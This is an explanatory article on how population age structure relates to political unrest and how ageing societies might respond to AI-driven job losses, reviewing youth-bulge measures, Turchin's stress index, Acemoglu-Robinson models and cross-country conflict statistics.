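# Population age structure and political unrest under rapid automation

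## What age structure is and why it is linked to unrest

A population's age structure is the distribution of its people across ages, and it varies widely between countries. In Niger 46% of people are under 15, while in Japan 11% are under 15 and 30% are 65 or older, according to *Median Age by Country, 2026*, a table of United Nations estimates. Since the 1960s historians and political scientists have argued that such differences affect political violence, and countries with many young adults have had more armed conflict than countries with older populations. Scholars disagree about how much of that is due to age and how much to the poverty and weak government that often go with a young population.

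Most rich countries now have old populations. If artificial intelligence (AI) takes over much of their work, their age structure may make unrest less likely, or it may only change how people act on their anger. The terms need defining first, because researchers have measured youth in incompatible ways and used "instability" for anything from a strike to a civil war.

### How populations grow younger, then older

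Countries move from a young to an old age structure through the demographic transition, the long shift from many births and early deaths to few births and late deaths. In *The Demographic Transition* (2003), Ronald Lee dates its start to about 1800, when mortality began to fall in Europe, and expects the last countries to complete it by about 2100. Death rates fall before birth rates, and Our World in Data's *Demographic transition* describes this sequence as very regular across countries.

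The first step makes a population younger. Longer lives eventually mean more old people, but the early gains in survival go mainly to infants and small children, and a baby who survives has the same effect on the age structure as an extra birth. As long as women keep having four to seven children each, every cohort (the people born in a given year or span of years) is larger than the one before it, and the typical age drops.

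Then births fall, while the large cohorts born earlier grow up. They crowd the schools, then the entry-level jobs, and later fill the middle of the working ages. For some decades the country has many workers for each child or pensioner, which can speed up economic growth. Economists call this the demographic dividend. Once the large cohorts retire, with small ones behind them, the country has an old population.

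China did all this within one lifetime. The usual summary measure is the median age, which splits a population into two equal halves. According to Our World in Data's *The median age in China has rapidly caught up*, China's median was about 22 in 1950 and fell to 18 by 1965, partly because more children survived while birth rates stayed high. The United Kingdom's median in 1965 was 34. Chinese births then fell steeply, and both countries now have a median of about 40. The country table in the UN Population Division's *World Population Highlights 2026* (2026) shows that China had 203 million people aged 15 to 24 in 2000 and 163 million in 2025, and the UN projects 82 million for 2050.

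The world as a whole has followed a similar path more slowly. Joseph Chamie, a former director of the UN Population Division, writes in IPS's *Population Age Structures of Countries* (2026) that the global median age was 22 in 1950, fell to 20 by 1970, and is now about 31. He expects it to reach about 36 by 2050. But the split between poorer and richer countries is growing. The UN Population Division projects that from 2025 to 2050 the number of young people will rise 16% in low- and lower-middle-income countries and fall almost 24% in richer ones.

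### Measuring a young population

Analysts often compare countries by sorting them into age-structural phases based on median age. *Separatist Conflicts Persist, While Revolutions Just "Age Away"* (Richard Cincotta, 2018) uses phases from the National Intelligence Council, which writes long-range assessments for the US government. A country is youthful at a median age of 25 or less, intermediate from 26 to 35, and mature from 36 to 45. Cincotta's *A Country's Age Distribution and Its Path to Development* adds a post-mature phase above that, with Japan as the example. *The Four Dividends* gives exact limits of 25.5, 35.5 and 45.5 years for borderline cases.

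The table below places nine countries on this scale, with median ages from *Median Age by Country, 2026* and youth shares from the UN Population Division.

| Country | Median age, 2026 | Phase | People aged 15–24 as % of everyone, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niger | 15.7 | Youthful | 20.6 |
| Nigeria | 18.3 | Youthful | 20.9 |
| Egypt | 24.7 | Youthful | 17.7 |
| India | 29.2 | Intermediate | 17.5 |
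| Iran | 34.5 | Intermediate | 13.4 |
| United States | 38.7 | Mature | 13.2 |
| China | 40.6 | Mature | 11.5 |
| Germany | 45.7 | Post-mature | 9.5 |
| Japan | 50.2 | Post-mature | 9.6 |

A country does not change abruptly when it crosses one of these thresholds. Germany is post-mature by only a fraction of a year, and Cincotta (2025) acknowledges in *Becoming a Net Receiver of International Migrants* that the categories are artificially discrete, a convenience for maps and discussion. A national median age can also hide a young minority within an old country. Sarah Staveteig (2005), in *The Young and the Restless*, gives the examples of the Chechens in Russia and the people of Northern Ireland in the United Kingdom.

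The other common measure is the youth bulge, which Jack Goldstone (2002), in *Population and Security*, defines as an unusually high proportion of people aged 15 to 24 relative to the total adult population (everyone aged 15 or over). Some writers extend the age range to 29. Several well-known studies instead divided the number of young people by the whole population, including children, which changes the result a good deal.

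Take a country of 100 people in which 45 are under 15, 20 are aged 15 to 24, and 35 are older. The young are 20 out of 100, or 20% of everyone. They are also 20 out of 55 adults, or 36%. Now take an older country with 15 children, 12 people aged 15 to 24, and 73 who are older. There the young are 12% of everyone and 12 out of 85 adults, or 14%. On the first measure the younger country has 1.7 times the youth share of the older one, and on the second it has 2.6 times. The general relation is

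youth share of adults = youth share of everyone ÷ (1 − share of children),

so that dividing by the whole population understates youth most in the countries with the most children. Real figures behave in the same way. In the table Niger has about twice Japan's youth share. Among adults the share is roughly 38% in Niger, 13.5% in China and just under 11% in Japan, so Niger's is three and a half times Japan's.

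Dividing by total population can also put countries in the wrong order. In 2000 people aged 15 to 24 were 23.8% of all Iranians and only 18.8% of all Nigeriens. Niger had the younger population, but Iran's birth rate had just collapsed, so it had few small children to dilute the figure. *A Clash of Generations?* (Henrik Urdal, 2012) plots the two measures against each other for that year, with Iran and Libya far out on one side and much of sub-Saharan Africa, Yemen and Afghanistan on the other.

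Urdal argues for measuring young people as a share of adults rather than of the whole population. Nearly all the theories hold that young adults come into conflict with older cohorts over jobs, posts and influence, or that a large cohort gets stuck in institutions built for smaller ones, and children do not compete for any of these things. He notes that two of the most cited studies of civil war, by James Fearon and David Laitin and by Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler, used the whole population and found no effect of youth. Staveteig tried both measures on the same data and found a link with civil war only when she compared the young with adults.

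Staveteig also objects to the word "bulge", because a bulge should be visible as a swelling in the age pyramid, the chart that stacks a population by age group. The United States had one in 1980, when the baby boomers were young adults. Iraq in 2005 did not, since each of its age groups was simply larger than the one above it. Yet people aged 15 to 29 equaled 91% of the population over 30 in Iraq and only 55% in the United States, so any of the usual definitions would give Iraq the bigger youth bulge. Staveteig prefers relative cohort size, the number of people aged 15 to 29 divided by the number aged 30 to 54, as a rough guide to how far schools and employers must expand to take in the newcomers. This ratio leaves out retired people, whose growing numbers in old countries lower the youth share of adults without making it any easier for a 22-year-old to find work.

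### What counts as unrest

Studies of "instability" cover events with very different causes and participants. The most violent are armed conflicts between a government and an organised opponent. Urdal uses a data set that counts a conflict once fighting kills at least 25 people in a year, whereas other researchers reserve "civil war" for conflicts with at least a thousand deaths. Cincotta separates revolutionary conflicts, fought to overthrow the central government, from separatist conflicts, fought to break away from it. He finds that ageing lowers the risk of revolutionary conflict far more than that of separatist conflict.

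A coup is a seizure of power by people inside the state, usually army officers, and it can begin without public support. A riot is crowd violence without lasting organisation. Demonstrations rely on large numbers of people. A strike relies on the employer's need for the strikers, so it is weaker if machines can do their work. Demonstrations and strikes may also grow into an unarmed uprising, a mass attempt to change a government or regime mainly without weapons. An armed uprising uses organised force. Protest voting, which means voting for parties or candidates outside the established ones, takes about an hour.

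Some people respond to a grievance in ways that hardly register as unrest, such as emigrating, no longer voting, or withdrawing from public life. Urdal describes emigration as an escape valve for countries with large youth cohorts, and Chamie reports for IPS that about half of Nigerians would like to leave their country.

Rebellion, protest and voting differ in the time and risk they involve. Joining a rebel army means leaving home for months and quite possibly dying, and few 60-year-olds will do it. But a 60-year-old can march, and can certainly vote. So a researcher who counts only battle deaths may record a country with an old population as peaceful in a year when a third of its voters abandoned the parties they had always supported.

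### Where the idea came from

The historian Herbert Möller made the argument in his 1968 article *Youth as a Force in the Modern World*. As Staveteig summarises it, he suggested that Europe's wars tended to come when young men made up a growing share of the population, and he thought the Nazi party's rise in Germany fit the same pattern.

Goldstone, a sociologist, developed the idea further in his 1991 book *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World*. In his later article he writes that most major revolutions, from the English one of the seventeenth century to those of twentieth-century developing countries, occurred where youth bulges were exceptionally large. This alone is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nearly every country before 1900 was young by present standards, and a list of revolutions leaves out the young countries that had none. He argues more convincingly that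 most young people have few duties to a family or a career, so leaders can mobilise them relatively easily, and that large young cohorts are often drawn to new ideas and religions. The danger is greater when a country educates many more young people than it has good positions for, as he thinks happened in Tudor England, France before 1789, late Tokugawa Japan and modern Iran.

In Goldstone's account, political violence occurs only when part of the elite leads the discontented and the state is vulnerable, for instance because it is short of money or its own elites have deserted it. A young population, poverty and inequality are not enough by themselves, even when poverty and inequality are getting worse. He concedes that statistical studies of population and conflict had reached inconsistent results.

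Samuel Huntington, the Harvard political scientist who wrote *The Clash of Civilizations*, brought the idea to a much wider public. In an interview with *The Observer* in October 2001, a few weeks after the September 11 attacks, he said that Islam was no more violent than other religions and that the key factor was demographic. He argued that the people who kill are generally men between 16 and 30, and that high birth rates from the 1960s to the 1980s had given the Muslim world a very large number of men that age. He added that "the bulge will fade", because birth rates there were already falling.

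### The question for old countries

In his last remark, Huntington predicts that populations will become more peaceful as they age. Urdal, under the heading "A geriatric peace?", also expects youth bulges to matter less in most regions by 2050. Both were thinking of organised killing, and neither asked how an old population responds to a new and serious grievance.

AI could create a grievance through a labour shock, a fast loss of jobs or wages for an identifiable group of workers. In a country with a median age of 45, that grievance may produce less unrest in total than it would in a younger country. Or people may be just as aggrieved but turn to demonstrations, protest votes, emigration or withdrawal instead of rebellion or rioting. Both could happen, if some of the anger disappears and the rest is expressed through voting.

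A low count of civil wars in old countries is compatible with either explanation. Telling them apart requires looking at several kinds of unrest and comparing places with similar grievances but different age structures. Such comparisons are hard to find because old countries also tend to be richer and have stronger states, which on Goldstone's account would keep unrest low whatever their age structure. But his point about educated people without suitable positions suggests that old countries could also be at risk. A country can have too few positions for its graduates because it produces too many graduates or because it loses graduate jobs, and the second does not require a youth bulge.

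## Theories: how age and wages combine to raise or lower unrest

People who join a rebellion or a march give up time, some safety and often pay. Young people on low wages usually have the least to give up, so most theories of unrest treat age and wages together. Theorists disagree about whether having little to give up is enough to explain violence or whether people also need a grievance. This matters for a country with an old population facing a labour shock, because ageing mostly changes how much people give up by taking part, while losing a job also changes their grievances.

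### Opportunity and motive

The economist Paul Collier, whose work on civil war Urdal reviews, saw rebels as a labour force. A recruit's opportunity cost is the income he gives up by joining. Where young adults are numerous and jobs are scarce or badly paid, that income is low, so a rebel group can recruit cheaply. On this opportunity account, a rebellion can start even if no one has become angrier.

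In the motive account, unrest begins with anger. The account draws on the theory of relative deprivation, in which people turn to violence because they have less than they think they are owed. Crowded schools and job markets can cause this anger, and so can an autocracy that keeps young people out of politics.

Urdal thinks scholars exaggerate the contrast between explanations based on cheap recruits and those based on grievance. Serious grievances are far more common than rebellions, so grievance alone would predict more violence than occurs. A poor, unemployed young man is both cheap to recruit and aggrieved, and Urdal accepts that his statistical results fit either explanation. Writing in World Politics Review, Goldstone adds that most countries with large youth bulges have stayed stable for decades, so neither cheap recruits nor frustrated ones can be enough to cause unrest.

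The two accounts disagree about education. If people weigh the income they would lose by joining unrest, schooling should reduce it, because educated men earn more. If people join out of frustration, more schooling can increase unrest, as in Goldstone's cases, where there were more graduates than good positions. Both accounts predict more unrest when a degree no longer brings a salary, because a graduate whose occupation AI has taken over has as little income to lose as an unskilled worker and also resents having been promised more.

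The idea that large cohorts face low pay comes from the economist Richard Easterlin. His cohort-size hypothesis, as Urdal reports it, is that the larger a generation is relative to others, the worse it tends to do economically. In *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability* (2013), Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of history, gives the American baby boomers as an example. After 1965 they entered the job market in such numbers that labour supply soon outgrew demand, and by the end of the 1970s real wages had stopped growing. In *Relative cohort size and the risk of civil war, 1961-2001*, Staveteig took her preferred measure of a young population from Easterlin.

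By Easterlin's reasoning, today's small cohorts in rich countries should do well, since employers have to compete for them. But the advantage also depends on the number of jobs. If a cohort is half the size of its parents' and two-thirds of entry-level jobs disappear, it has a third fewer openings per person than its parents' cohort had.

### The decision to take part

Sociologists who study protest explain why many activists are young by what Doug McAdam called biographical availability, the absence of personal constraints that make activism harder or riskier. *A two-stage model for a two-stage process* (Beyerlein and Hipp, 2006) explains that marriage and children take up time and make jail or injury worse because somebody else depends on the protester. A job also takes up time, and an employer may punish an employee for protesting. Young adults have few of these ties. Retired people with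 grown children also have few, so on this theory activism should dip in middle age and rise again afterwards.

For years the evidence did not support the theory. McAdam found that, among applicants to Freedom Summer, the 1964 project that brought volunteers to Mississippi, those who were married or had full-time jobs were more likely to go. Beyerlein and Hipp pointed out that McAdam and most later researchers had sampled only people who had already applied or joined. Using a national sample of Americans, they looked separately at who was willing to protest and which of those people did. Family and work ties strongly reduced willingness but had no effect on whether willing people took part. Middle-aged people therefore protest less because fewer of them are willing to.

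These ideas fit into one comparison. A person takes part if

G > W + R,

where G is the expected gain from taking part, W is the income given up, and R is the expected punishment (the chance of jail, injury or death, multiplied by what the person and the family would lose). G includes only what a person gets by taking part, such as pay, loot, a post in the new government, or the satisfaction of acting on a grievance. A better government benefits people who stayed at home as well, so it gives nobody a selfish reason to fight. Acemoglu and Robinson (2001), in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, cite evidence that revolutionary leaders do concentrate on private rewards.

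The invented figures below show the separate effects of age and job loss. In this example, a month with a rebel group is worth 600 to anyone who joins.

| Person | Income given up (W) | Expected punishment (R) | Total cost | Joins? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22, employed | 500 | 200 | 700 | No |
| Aged 22, laid off | 0 | 200 | 200 | Yes |
| Aged 50 with children, employed | 900 | 800 | 1,700 | No |
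| Aged 50 with children, laid off | 0 | 800 | 800 | No |

Losing their jobs reduces W to zero for both people, but the 50-year-old's R is still high enough to keep him from rebelling. If the state paid unemployment benefits that a rebel would forfeit, W would not fall to zero, and benefits of more than 400 would keep the 22-year-old from rebelling too.

Suppose instead that the choice is whether to join a one-day march, which is worth 30 to each of them and carries a risk equivalent to losing 5. The employed 50-year-old would lose about 40 in pay, so he goes to work. Once laid off, he faces only the risk, so he marches. The same job loss therefore turns the 22-year-old into a rebel and the 50-year-old into a demonstrator. A country with many 50-year-olds and few 22-year-olds would then see more marches and fewer rebels, which is a simple form of redirection. A retired neighbour has no wages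 to lose, so the layoffs affect her only through any grievance she feels on behalf of others.

Young people can also have more to lose from unrest, though. A 22-year-old who is killed or imprisoned may lose forty years of earnings and a 60-year-old only a few, so young people with good prospects have strong reasons to be careful. A recession reduces W for a year or two, but if AI permanently removed the careers that young people had trained for, R would fall as well, because a criminal record does little harm to somebody with no career to lose.

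### The stress index

Goldstone proposed a way to add up such pressures for a whole society in his 1991 book, as part of his explanation of the English Revolution. Turchin kept the logic and changed the formulas. His political stress indicator is

Ψ = MMP × EMP × SFD,

in which MMP is mass mobilisation potential, or pressure from the general population, EMP is elite mobilisation potential, and SFD is state fiscal distress, which is government debt relative to GDP multiplied by public distrust of the state. The part that contains age is

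MMP = (1 ÷ w) × (urban share of the population) × (share of the population aged 20 to 29).

Here w is the relative wage, a typical worker's wage divided by GDP per head. Turchin prefers the median wage to the average because a few very high salaries raise the average, and *The Structural-Demographic State of Japan III* (Turchin, 2026) uses the median for Japan. He includes the urban share because people who live close together find it easier to act together. He includes people in their twenties because a sudden rise in their numbers lowers wages and because he considers them especially open to radical ideas. He divides their number by the total population, including children, a practice Urdal criticises.

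Suppose a country ages until the share of its population in their twenties falls from 22% to 15%. If nothing else changes, mass mobilization potential (MMP) falls by about 32%. To bring MMP back to its old level, the relative wage would also have to fall by about 32%. If the urban share of the population rose from 60% to 75% over the same period, a fall of about 15% in the relative wage would be enough.

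The relative wage can fall by 32% without anyone taking a pay cut, if wages stand still while GDP per head grows by 47%. That takes about nineteen years at 2% growth a year, and about eight at 5%. According to this formula, if AI raised output quickly and the gains went to the owners of capital, the fall in the relative wage could cancel the calming effect of ageing within a decade.

Turchin also estimated what moves wages, using American data from 1927 to 2012. He measured the demand for labour as output divided by output per hour, which gives the hours of work the economy needs. In his regression, a 1% fall in labour demand relative to supply went with a fall of about 1.65% in real wages roughly five years later. By that estimate, demand would have to fall about 21% relative to supply for wages to drop 32%. Ageing helps a second time by shrinking the workforce. With a tenth fewer workers,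 demand would have to fall about 29% to produce the same drop in wages. These figures give at most an idea of scale, because they come from a single country and from series that mostly rose together, which are easy to fit closely.

### What multiplication assumes

Turchin assumes the multiplicative form rather than estimating it. Stachowiak and Pasek (2024) rebuilt the index with Polish data in *Political Stress Index of Poland*. They call the form a good starting place for a phenomenon that has no fundamental theory, and note that equal weights are only one choice. The 32% fall in relative wages needed to offset ageing depends on those weights. It would be 54% if stress rose with the square of the youth share, and 17% if stress rose with the square of 1 ÷ w.

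Multiplication also means that the same wage loss adds less stress in an older country. Halving the relative wage doubles MMP everywhere, but it doubles a smaller number where fewer people are in their twenties. In this index, ageing can therefore dampen unrest but not change its form, because Ψ is a single number that doesn't distinguish a riot from a protest vote. The formula also doesn't account for whose wages fell. A million layoffs among 55-year-olds affect the index through w, but their effect is scaled by the number of people in their twenties. The formula doesn't count the older workers themselves as potential participants in unrest.

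Stachowiak and Pasek found that the index for Poland rose as communism fell, when the country also had a youth bulge. A second bulge around 2006 brought no revolt. They suggest emigration as one reason, since the share of emigrants who were in their twenties rose from 20% to over 40% after Poland joined the European Union in 2004. Since 2010 their data-based index has declined slightly, although Polish politics has become more polarised and large women's marches have taken place. They count this against the index, but one would expect the same pattern if discontent had moved into elections and peaceful demonstrations.

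A harder test is under way in Japan, which has the oldest population of any large country. In *A Structural-Demographic Analysis of Japan*, Orlandi and Turchin (2025) calculated the index and projected it to 2050 under several scenarios. They plan to check the forecasts after ten years.

### Surplus elites

Turchin's elite term has two parts:

EMP = (1 ÷ ε) × E ÷ (s × N).

E is the number of elites, N the total population, s the number of government posts per inhabitant, and ε the average elite income divided by GDP per head. EMP therefore rises when elites earn less or when more of them compete for each post. He uses the term elite overproduction for a society that has more elites and would-be elites than positions for them. He considers the most dangerous people to be the counter-elites, who wanted a high position, failed to get one and turned radical.

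Wages that lag behind economic growth eventually produce a surplus of elites, because employers keep more of the output and more people become wealthy. At first the elites' average income rises. Then their numbers grow faster than the income they divide, so the average falls and they begin to fight one another for a share. In Turchin's reconstruction of the United States before the Civil War, relative wages began to fall after 1820, and elite numbers began to grow rapidly after 1840.

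Turchin leaves age out of EMP to avoid counting the youth share twice. Ageing therefore does not directly reduce EMP, and a shock to educated workers could outweigh ageing's reduction of MMP. Suppose AI removes a quarter of elite posts and cuts the average elite income by a fifth, while everyone who held or wanted such a post still wants one. EMP rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (0.75 × 0.80), or 1.67. Multiplied by the 0.68 from the ageing example, this makes total stress about 14% higher than before the country aged.

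The calculation stretches the formula, since Turchin's s covers only government jobs and AI would mostly affect private ones. An article in Small Wars Journal (2025) makes the same extension without the formula, arguing that a collapse of elite employment under artificial general intelligence, AI that matches human intelligence across the board, could be politically catastrophic for the whole country. Goldstone's account of the Soviet Union is consistent with this argument. He writes that between 1970 and 1991 the country had hardly any population growth but trained far more young men in technical subjects than it would promote, and left most of them in blue-collar jobs. He lists these men among the groups that mobilised against the regime.

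The opposite problem is also possible. Because ε is an average, a few people who became extremely rich from AI could raise it while most lawyers and programmers were losing income. EMP would then fall while the number of disappointed graduates grew.

Mounk, in *There Is No Surplus Elite in America*, rejects the whole thesis as conceptually confused and empirically false. The weakest point is certainly the definition of an elite. Turchin's supporting evidence is mostly about rich people and politicians: the share of American households worth over $10 million rose from 0.08% in 1983 to 0.40% in 2007, and the number of candidates for the House of Representatives grew 54% between 2000 and 2010. Neither figure measures unemployed graduates. (By 2012 the number of House candidates had dropped back by about a tenth.)

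The equations are also fragile. Stachowiak and Pasek show that elite numbers enter EMP twice, once directly and once through average income, so 10% more elites raise EMP by about 21%. When they ran Turchin's equation for elite numbers on Polish data since 1950, it put elites at 93% of the population in the 1990s. Counting actual managers, doctors, lawyers and similar professions gave far more plausible results. The idea that blocked ambition makes people radical may still be right, but the size of the effect is unknown.

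In a December 2025 essay for the French magazine *Le Point*, Peter Turchin applied the idea to elections, connecting Zohran Mamdani's victory in the New York mayoral race with the anger of educated people who could not get into the elite. If he is right, surplus elites in a mature country can cause a political upset without violence.

### When elites share

Unrest also affects how much a ruling elite gives away. The economists Acemoglu and Robinson built a model of this to explain why some countries became stable democracies. At first, a rich minority rules and sets taxes, while a poor majority cannot vote but can revolt. A revolution permanently gives the poor a share of the country's wealth, leaves the rich with nothing, and destroys part of that year's income. Income is lower in a recession, so the poor lose less by revolting then, and the model's assumptions rule out revolt in normal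 times.

When a recession comes, the poor stay at home only if

income now + transfer + future under the elite ≥ income in a year of revolt + future after a revolution.

The rich pay the poor the smallest transfer that prevents unrest, and nothing if the poor would stay peaceful anyway. The rich cannot commit to paying after the recession ends, because the threat of unrest will have passed.

In another invented example, the transfer needed to prevent a revolt shrinks quickly as the revolt becomes more destructive. The poor are 80% of the population and have 40% of the wealth, which a revolt would raise to 42%. A recession comes in one year out of five and cuts incomes by 40%, and people value each future year 10% less than the year before. If a revolt would destroy half of a year's income, the rich have to raise the poor's recession incomes by 7.7% to prevent it. If it would destroy 60%,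 they have to add only 3.9%, and above about 70% they add nothing.

Acemoglu and Robinson's model does not include age, but the obvious way to add it is to assume that revolt is harder for an older population, for the reasons in the table above. If the threat of revolt then falls lastingly, the elite shares less, and below a certain level of threat it shares nothing, even if inequality is high and people resent it. In Turchin's index, by contrast, ageing reduces pressure proportionally but never removes it. In both, inequality has the opposite effect to ageing. The less the poor own, the more they gain from revolt, so AI that concentrated wealth would offset some of the effect of ageing.

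A threat of revolt that is equally strong but less frequent raises the transfer needed to prevent it. If a revolt still destroys half a year's income but recessions come one year in ten instead of one in five, the rich have to add about 13% instead of 7.7%, because the poor know they may wait a long time for the next payment. If the threat is rare enough, no affordable transfer will satisfy the poor, and the rich have to offer something they cannot easily take back. In the model, this is the vote, which lets the poor majority set taxes. Acemoglu and Robinson think this is broadly how Britain, France, Germany and Sweden became democracies. By the same logic, people who expected to lose their power to disrupt as they aged, or as machines replaced them, would do better to demand permanent rights now than generous payments.

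Most rich countries with old populations are already democracies. In what Acemoglu and Robinson call a fully consolidated democracy, the median voter, the one in the middle when voters are ranked by the tax they prefer, sets taxes by weighing the money received against the waste that taxation causes. The threat of revolt does not affect this choice, so a decline in the threat would not change taxes. This leaves open what tax an elderly median voter would prefer.

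If the poor could no longer revolt, democracies vulnerable to a coup would be less safe. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the rich stage a coup when they would gain more from ruling alone instead of living under democracy than they would lose in the turmoil. Ruling alone is unattractive partly because the next recession may force them to pay the poor or give back the vote. Without the threat of revolt, that drawback would disappear and a coup would become more tempting. Acemoglu and Robinson do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from their condition for a coup. The poor would then have to accept lower taxes in bad years to keep their democracy, and they would lose it if even a tax of zero did not satisfy the rich.

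## Cross-country statistics on armed conflict

Most statistical studies of civil war use the country-year, one country observed for one year, as their unit. Researchers look for what distinguishes the few country-years in which a conflict broke out from the many in which none did. Urdal (2004), in *The Devil in the Demographics*, counted 207 outbreaks of internal armed conflict between 1950 and 2000 in all the world's states and most of its colonies, roughly one for every 45 country-years.

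### Urdal's estimates

Urdal fitted a logistic regression,

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b × (youth share of adults) + controls,

where p is the chance that a conflict breaks out in a given year. His controls were infant mortality (a gauge of development), democracy, recent economic growth, population size and the country's history of conflict. For independent states b came to 0.066, so each extra percentage point of youth raised the risk by about 7%. When he added colonies and very small states, b fell to 0.045, or about 5% a point.

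Later writers usually cite Urdal's 2006 journal article, which covers the same years and in which he estimates that the risk of conflict rises by just over 4% for each percentage point increase in young people's share of the adult population. In 2000 that share was 15% in the median rich country and at least 35% in 44 developing countries. The increases compound, and Urdal calculates that this twenty-point difference raises the risk by 150%. The yearly risk can still be low. If it were 1% in the older country, it would be 2.5% in the younger one, and the chance of at least one outbreak in a decade would be about 10% in the older country and 22% in the younger.

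Urdal attributed the null result in Collier and Hoeffler's World Bank studies to their measure of youth, and tested this by using that measure in his own model. The estimate stayed positive but became less precise and was no longer statistically significant at the 5% level, with p-values of 0.09 and 0.08 in the two versions he published.

He also tested Huntington's claim that countries become especially prone to war once young people exceed a critical share of the population. He found no such threshold, and a smooth rise in risk fitted the data better than a jump. This suggests that a country's risk of conflict falls gradually as its population ages.

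The result is weaker for the 1990s and for wars. When Urdal split the period, each additional percentage point in the youth share raised the risk of conflict by 8% from 1950 to 1989 but did not raise it from 1990 to 2000, when the estimate was slightly negative. The later period has less than a quarter of the observations, so the null result may be partly due to chance, but it is still a problem for forecasts based on the older data. Urdal's 2007 slides, *The Demographics of Political Violence*, describe the finding as robust for low-intensity conflicts but not for wars.

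Urdal's 2006 article also found that countries with a larger share of young people had more terrorism and rioting from 1984 to 1995. Economic decline and a rapid expansion of higher education strengthened the link between youth and terrorism, but not between youth and rioting. For armed conflict, the link with youth was strongest in the harshest autocracies and about as strong in the most democratic countries. Urdal suggests that young people have more reason to rebel in autocracies and more opportunity to do so in democracies.

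### Revolutions and separatist wars

Wars to overthrow a government and wars to leave a country may have different causes, and pooling them may hide the effect of age. Yair and Miodownik (2016), in *Youth bulge and civil war*, separated ethnic from non-ethnic wars in three data sets that other scholars had used. They found that the youth share affected the outbreak of non-ethnic wars but had no effect on ethnic ones. They argue that young people in large cohorts have worse economic prospects, and that their economic position contributes to non-ethnic wars. An earlier American project, the State Failure Task Force, had found that youth bulges did raise the risk of ethnic conflict, although Urdal notes that other scholars criticised how it chose its cases.

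Cincotta extended the test to countries that had recently been at war. He grouped countries by how many of the previous four years they had spent in conflict (none, one or two, three or four) and plotted each group's risk against median age. The risk of revolutionary conflict fell with age in all three groups. The risk of separatist conflict hardly changed with age, and a recent war raised the risk of another one at any median age. Cincotta (2018) adds in *Age-structure and Intra-state Conflict* that a new revolutionary war is rare in a peaceful country with a median age over 30. Separatist conflicts continued in Myanmar, India, Turkey, Israel and Thailand as their populations aged.

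According to Cincotta, the link between age structure and separatist conflict broke in the late 1990s, when several separatist wars, mostly in Asia, continued in countries that had left the youthful phase. This may help explain Urdal's null result for the 1990s. Cincotta thinks researchers will have to measure the age structure of the minority itself, because a national median age mainly describes the majority.

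A country's past wars make it harder to judge how much a young population adds to its risk of conflict. Marc Sommers, a sociologist who studies young Africans, argued in 2011 that the youth bulge theory would be of little use in the future because most of Africa's recent wars were over, and he named seven young countries that had made peace. Cincotta found that four of the seven fought again in the next five years. Together, the seven spent 31% of those years in conflict, compared with 23% for youthful countries generally. This counts against Sommers, but countries that have just ended a war relapse more often than others, so their history probably explains some of the gap.

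### The same country over time

Urdal's model compares countries with one another as well as with their own past, and Niger differs from Sweden in more ways than any list of controls can cover. *Age structure and political violence* (Weber 2019) uses a stricter method, comparing each country only with itself. It covers 183 countries from 1996 to 2015 and measures youth as people aged 15 to 29. Deaths from terrorism and internal conflict generally rose and fell with a country's youth ratio. This pattern also helped Weber predict data he had not used to build the model.

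Weber cautions that the association between age structure and conflict does not appear in all circumstances and is sensitive to modelling choices. Over twenty years, a country's median age may rise by only five or six years, and its schools, wages and government usually change as well. His results make it much less likely that the link only reflects differences between rich and poor countries, but they cannot show that age was the cause.

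### Rainfall and the size of a generation

Causation can also run from war to age structure. If fighting kills mainly children and old people, the youth share rises. Ludwig (2013) dealt with this in *Youth Bulge and Mid-Life Moderation* by using rainfall in the year a generation was born as an instrumental variable, an outside factor that affects the outcome only by shifting the suspected cause.

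About 96% of farming in sub-Saharan Africa depends on rain. After a dry season, families eat less and spend less on health care, more babies die, and the cohort stays smaller as it ages. Using data for 1960 to 2009, Ludwig argues that rain in 1980 has little to do with politics in 1997 except through the number of 17-year-olds.

The method divides one estimate by another. A year with 10% less rain reduced the number of men aged 15 to 19 seventeen years later by about 0.4%, and the chance of a new conflict that year by about 0.54 percentage points. If rain affected conflict only through the size of the cohort, each 1% increase in young men raises the yearly risk of a new conflict by 0.54 ÷ 0.4, or about 1.4 percentage points. Ludwig also tested rainfall from 29 years before the outbreak to one year after it. Only rainfall 17 and 19 years before had a clear link to conflict, as one would expect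 if the risk of conflict rises when a cohort reaches the job market.

Ludwig's other result, which bears more directly on ageing, is that an extra 1% of men aged 40 to 44 lowered the risk of conflict by 0.8 points. He describes a pool of potential recruits that men enter in their late teens and leave in their mid-forties, so a large generation raises the risk when it enters and lowers it when it leaves. He found that good harvests, foreign aid and urbanisation all weakened the effect of a large young cohort. The published version, *Youth Bulges and Civil Conflict* (Flückiger and Ludwig, 2018), used droughts in the birth year and found that 1% more people aged 15 to 19 raised the chance of an outbreak by 1.2 points and the chance of being in conflict at all by 2.3 points. The effect was on low-intensity conflict, and the study found no effect for the age groups just below and just above.

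The direction of these estimates is easier to believe than their size. If people aged 15 to 24 are a third of adults, raising their share by one percentage point means about 3% more young people. By Ludwig's estimate, that adds about 4 percentage points to the yearly risk. By Urdal's, it adds 4 to 7% of a risk of about 2%, or roughly 0.1 points. Africa has more wars than the average region, but not enough to explain a roughly fortyfold difference. Ludwig's instrument, rain at birth, also predicts cohort size only loosely. In Ludwig's main version, the link is 2.5 times its standard error. Squaring that number gives a rough test of the instrument's strength, and the result is about 6, while economists usually want at least 10. A weak instrument can badly distort the final estimate.

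### Young people or simply more people

Countries with a large young generation usually also have growing populations, and the growth may be what leads to conflict. *Population and Conflict* (Acemoglu, Fergusson and Johnson, 2020) makes the most serious case for this. The paper uses the wave of medical discoveries that began in the 1940s, including penicillin and the insecticide DDT, as an instrument for population growth. For each country, the instrument is the sum of the 1940 death rates from 13 infectious diseases, with each rate set to zero once the world had a remedy for that disease. Countries with more disease in 1940 therefore had more to gain from the discoveries, for reasons unrelated to their politics.

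The average gain raised a country's population by about 45%. Population roughly doubled in their sample between 1940 and 1980, and they estimate that an increase of that size caused about 4.2 more years of civil war in the 1980s than in the 1940s. Before 1940, the countries that later gained most had no unusual trends in population or conflict, which supports the design.

They then added the share of people aged 15 to 34, and the effect of population stayed about the same. A larger youth share was associated with slightly less conflict in the simple regressions, and it had no significant effect once they used the instrument. Taken at face value, this contradicts Urdal and Ludwig.

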